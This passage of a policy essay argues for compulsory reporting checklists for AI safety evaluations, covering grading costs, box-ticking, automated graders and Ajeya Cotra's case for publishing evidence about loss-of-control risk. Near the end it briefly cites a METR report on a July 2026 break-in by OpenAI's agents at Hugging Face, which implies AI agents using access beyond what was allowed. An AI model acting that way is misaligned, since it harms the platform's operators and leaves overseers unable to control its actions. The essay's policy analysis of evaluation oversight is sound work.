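If no law requires these details and no official guidance recommends them, governments could make a checklist compulsory. The burden on developers would be small compared with the work of grading. In the invented study, the graders spent more than 100 hours reading responses, while the developer could fill in the checklist in an afternoon from records it should already have. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect their inventory of claims to take several hours for a paper that makes safety claims, and minutes for one that doesn't.

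Outside checking is more expensive. Charnock and colleagues note that companies need staff to arrange secure access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, warns that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and adds that exact replication may be infeasible when the methods are sensitive. These are good reasons not to require an attestation for every claim in a 200-page card, but they are not good reasons to exempt the few claims that justify a release.

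Box-ticking is a more serious worry, and supporters of scrutiny share it. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and ISED warns that overly rigid templates may encourage gaming. OpenMined's *Building a Framework for External Scrutiny of Frontier AI Models* recommends a "searching attitude", in which evaluators look for unknown problems instead of just following a list.

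A form can reduce the problem by requiring numbers instead of ticks. To report a blinding index, a developer has to ask its graders to guess what was hidden from them, whereas it can tick "blinded" without checking whether the blinding worked. Developers can still game the numbers, for instance by adding obviously dangerous responses to raise kappa. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures, and want a separate body to oversee the auditors.

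Critics can also argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluations of frontier capabilities lack technical standards and that assessors' methods differ, which makes results hard to compare. A law that required a particular agreement statistic or number of graders might soon become outdated. But a reporting requirement would not dictate methods. A developer could leave its graders unblinded and use no statistic, as long as it said so and published the table of verdicts.

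If a checklist applied only to human evaluation, a developer could avoid it by replacing its experts with an automated grader. The rules would therefore have to cover automated grading too, including whether any person had checked it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when the risk is that humans lose control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague to confirm or refute, and none covers all the important questions, so an auditor's approval would add little. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to first produce far more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

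Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the industry could help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

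This is a stronger argument against relying on confidential audits than against reporting checklists, which would make some of the evidence public. But it does show a limit of checklists, because a developer could describe its graders perfectly and still never test the most important risk.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has an appendix on its methods but doesn't include the prompts METR used. Cotra still thinks a careful reader can interpret that evidence about as well as METR can. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its November assessment of Anthropic with most of the key evidence redacted. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was measuring. But the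 redactions leave outside scientists unable to tell whether METR weighed the evidence correctly.
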